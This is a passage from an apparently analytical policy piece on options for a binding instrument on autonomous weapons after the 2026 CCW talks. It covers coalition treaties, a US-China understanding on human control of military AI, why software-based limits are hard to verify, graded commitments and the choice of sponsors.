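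Estimating how many states would join a treaty is harder than counting votes. Between 98 and 130 states support a binding instrument, depending on the count. If they joined at the same rate as states that endorsed the 2014 pledge on nuclear weapons, the treaty would have between 57 and 75 members. At the rate for the cluster munitions declaration, it would have between 81 and 108. Each rate comes from a single campaign, and members took years to ratify.

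Human Rights Watch has argued for years that negotiating in the Assembly or in an independent forum would be better than waiting for the CCW. One clear advantage of the Assembly over a process outside the UN is that every state already has a seat, including the third of UN members outside the CCW. Many of these are small African, Caribbean and Pacific countries that want a treaty. The text could also be stricter, since no state could veto a prohibition.

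Opponents of this route object that major military powers would be missing. Six of the 12 declared treaty opponents (the United States, Russia, India, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Israel) accounted for just over half of the world's military spending in 2024, by the Stockholm institute's estimates. Changing the forum could also reduce support in eastern Europe, where six states abstained in 2024 on the resolution that set up consultations in New York.

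### A treaty among willing states

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will now have to act outside the CCW. Rauf, who is more cautious, told Deen that a new Oslo process depends on whether the 2027–28 talks achieve anything and whether treaty supporters have the political will to change venue.

The 76 states that have called for negotiations are enough to start them, since they outnumber the founders of either the landmine or the cluster munitions campaign. All seven states behind October's proposal had joined that call in 2025, though only four of them (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) later endorsed the Pathways. The organisers could also keep opponents from diluting the text by admitting only governments that accept its aim, as Canada did in 1996.

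A treaty among a coalition of willing states could demand the most, because they could adopt all the rules that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes. Since 2021 it has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target and on where, for how long and at what scale they operate. In August 2026 its president joined the UN in pressing for a binding instrument (*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, The Irish Times, 2026).

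The weakness of this route is that few members would have to give anything up. None of the ten leading developers is sure to join, and six are declared opponents. France seems the most likely of the ten to join, since it joined the 2025 call and gave up its cluster munitions under the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Brazil read out the call in Geneva but has never joined that convention, so its support for talks in the CCW does not guarantee that it would join a process outside it.

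Supporters have a reply that does not depend on stigma. Most potential members do not build autonomous weapons, but many could buy them within a few years. A treaty that stopped them from buying would close part of the export market to manufacturers in Türkiye, Israel and elsewhere, even if it bound no current producer. The effect would depend on whether members would otherwise have bought the weapons, which the voting record can't show.

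### An agreement among the leading military powers

On 19 November 2026, during the Geneva conference, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* had reported in September that the two leaders would create a channel between them on AI safety.

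These two countries account for about 48 per cent of the world's military spending, so a promise they both kept would affect more weapons than a treaty among a hundred smaller states. It would also address the prisoner's dilemma directly, because each government mainly fears falling behind the other. Bessent argued that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. States have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence website.

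The recorded votes suggest that nuclear-armed states accept human control more readily in their own words than in a UN text. RSIS notes that all nine voted against or abstained on the 2025 resolution about AI in nuclear command. Yet four of them (the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France) have promised human control over nuclear decisions in their own statements.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. The word "major" may also exclude most of what the Geneva talks concern, since a drone that finds and destroys one tank is hardly a major operation. A written agreement could be more exact, for example by requiring a human decision before any nuclear launch or banning autonomous attacks on the other side's nuclear command systems. Another essay in War on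 the Rocks doubts that the old logic of arms control applies to AI, because a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly offers less reason for restraint than nuclear parity did. People in countries such as Sudan, where drones are already killing civilians, would have no say in the terms of a US-China agreement.

### Why limits on software are hard to verify

However a limit comes about, a cautious government will want to know whether its rivals are keeping it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that rivals seldom agree to limits, even when arming costs both sides more than negotiating the same result, because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. Often no level of monitoring does both.

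The earlier model of an arms race can include this trade-off. An evenly matched state valued mutual restraint at 3, having no rule at 2, and keeping a rule that its rival breaks at 1. Let p be the chance that the rival cheats, and E the harm from what monitoring gives away. Joining is then worth:

3(1 − p) + 1·p − E = 3 − 2p − E

The state joins only if this is more than 2. All the figures in the next table are invented.

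| Limit and monitoring | p | E | Value of joining | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, satellite photographs | 20% | 0.1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Weapon autonomy, no inspections | 70% | 0 | 1.6 | No |
| Weapon autonomy, inspectors see the weapons but not the code | 45% | 0.2 | 1.9 | No |
| Weapon autonomy, inspectors read the code | 20% | 0.8 | 1.8 | No |

A missile silo is large, fixed and visible from orbit, and a photograph of it reveals little sensitive information. Autonomy can be a software setting that determines whether a drone waits for a pilot's approval, so two drones may look identical even though only one complies with a rule. To check, an inspector would have to read the code, which also shows how the drone recognises its targets and therefore how an enemy could fool it. Even if the drone passes inspection, its owner can install a different version of the software the next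 day.

*Dual Use Deception* breaks this difficulty into two parts. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, which determines how much monitoring they need. The second is how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the civilian economy, which determines how much inspectors see that is unrelated to the agreement. Autonomy in software has military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and it is deeply built into both sectors. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) adds that small satellites and AI may help less than people expect, because information that improves monitoring can also improve an enemy's targeting.

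The argument applies less to rules whose violation would do limited harm. Many governments joined the landmine treaty and the protocol on blinding lasers, though neither has routine inspections. In the model, if keeping a rule the rival breaks is worth 1.9 instead of 1, joining is worth 2.23 even with no inspections and a 70 per cent chance of cheating, so the state would join. The argument applies more to rules on autonomous weapons that might decide a battle, as eastern European governments have shown by leaving the landmine treaty.

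Rules on use are easier to check than rules on possession because use leaves evidence. Armies recover and examine enemy drones. Wreckage may reveal software capable of choosing a target, though not whether an operator approved the strike. The launching army's logs could show that. A treaty could require a member to disclose the log of a disputed strike to a neutral body, which would expose one incident and not a whole programme. A government could still falsify the log, so this would deter careless violations better than deliberate ones.

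### Breadth, depth and the choice of sponsor

*AI and Arms Control* argues that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, because the technology is widely available and has many civilian uses, but that states could prohibit or regulate particular uses. The voting record is consistent with this argument. Support is widest for general principles and shrinks as a text comes closer to constraining a weapon.

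A narrow text can still be weak. States banned blinding lasers easily because they gave up little. A ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot predict would probably attract the most military support, because commanders don't want such weapons either. A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would change much more, and armies fighting with drones would resist it. A treaty requiring human control over nuclear launches would fall between these. Several nuclear-armed states already claim to practise such control, so the treaty would change little in their current conduct, but it could prevent a dangerous change later.

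Broad texts are useful preparation for later negotiations. The September definition, for instance, gives negotiators something to work from even if the CCW never adopts a protocol. But governments may endorse a broad text and then stop negotiating. Sponsors could reduce that risk by including a date for the next negotiation in the text, which the Pathways to Action does not do.

The choice of sponsor matters more for a treaty than for a resolution, because a treaty needs sponsors who can persuade particular states to join. Russia's authorship seems to have hurt its draft resolution on civilian AI, but Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons have won about 160 votes each year with modest sponsors. The seven states that proposed treaty negotiations in October are three from Europe, three from Latin America, and New Zealand. None is from Africa or Asia, and none is a leading developer. Adding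 Nigeria would help in West Africa, where governments have already declared support for a treaty. Nigeria's defence minister called in September for rules that preserve "meaningful human control", according to Løvold.

Adding France would do more than either change, because it would show that a government with a large arms industry expected to be bound by the rules. South Korea is well placed to lead on declarations but not on a treaty, which it opposes. RSIS expects middle powers to decide whether the REAIM summits continue, and advises that any fourth summit focus on putting guardrails into practice instead of writing another outcome document.

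### Graded commitments

Governments don't have to choose between a declaration and a ban. They can take on duties in steps, each asking for a little more than the last:

- Reporting: publish a yearly account of national policy on military AI, including how the state reviews new weapons.
- Weapons reviews: accept a legal duty to review every autonomous weapon before use, and again after major software updates.
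- Shared reviews: let officials from another member attend some of them.
- Limits on use: restrict targets, areas and operating times.
- Prohibitions: give up particular weapons.

Weapons reviews are the most promising of these steps for bringing in developers. India, Israel, Türkiye and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I, which requires its parties to conduct such reviews. A separate duty to review autonomous weapons would be a new treaty obligation for those four. It would require little change from them, since the United States, at least, already carries out such reviews as policy, but for the same reason it would also achieve little in practice.

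Steps of this kind also give better evidence of what governments want. Assume, as in the earlier example, that half of all governments would accept a binding rule. Suppose that 80 per cent of these willing governments and 40 per cent of the unwilling ones agree to report. The willing share of those that report is then 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or 67 per cent. If 60 per cent of the willing and 15 per cent of the unwilling also let foreign officials attend a review, the willing share of governments that took both steps is 89 per cent. This is close to the 92 per cent for the single step of accepting foreign inspectors. The calculation assumes that unwilling governments that take the first step are no more likely than other unwilling governments to take the second. A determined bluffer might take both, so the real figure would be lower.

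The CCW already works partly this way, because a state joins the convention by accepting at least two of its protocols and can add others later. The "framework protocol" that delegates discussed in Geneva could have extended the method to autonomous weapons, with basic duties for every member and stricter ones for volunteers. According to Løvold, nobody there seemed to know what the term meant. Sponsors who wanted to revive the idea would have to explain it well before the next meeting. They would also have to guard against the most obvious abuse, which is a government taking the first step and then citing it for years as a reason not to take another.

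### What the four views would advise

Treaty supporters would do better to work through the European Union than to win over Washington and expect its allies to follow. No NATO ally joined the United States in voting against the two AI resolutions in 2025, whereas EU members do tend to act together. A common EU position in favour of a treaty would cover 27 states, including Estonia and Poland, which now oppose one. Russia's fight over the EU's speaking rights suggests that it also sees the EU as a force in these talks.

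The capability view suggests binding rivals at the same time instead. A treaty could take effect only once named states had ratified it, so that nobody would disarm alone. The nuclear test ban treaty used this method and is still not in force three decades later, because several of the 44 states it names have not ratified it. Reciprocity is more flexible. Many states that joined the 1925 ban on chemical and biological warfare reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy used such weapons first. A similar clause might reassure Finland or Lithuania about a treaty that Russia refused to join, but it would also weaken the rule in the wars where people most need it.

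Analysts who stress regime type and humanitarian commitments would start with the governments that have kept such promises before, without waiting for the rest. They would also write scrutiny into the treaty, for example by requiring governments to present their weapons reviews to parliament. This advice best suits a treaty among willing states, but for some time its members would mostly be governments with little to give up.

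Sceptics would tell negotiators to ask each government for a concession it would rather not make, instead of counting supporters. Their best evidence is the last night in Geneva. Under consensus, any treaty supporter could have refused the final wording, just as Russia refused the earlier drafts. Dozens of the governments present wanted a binding instrument, and Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject a mandate of this kind, but none of those governments blocked the decision. They chose to keep the process going rather than hold firm and see it collapse. They may have judged that weak talks were better than none, or expected to need the CCW later.
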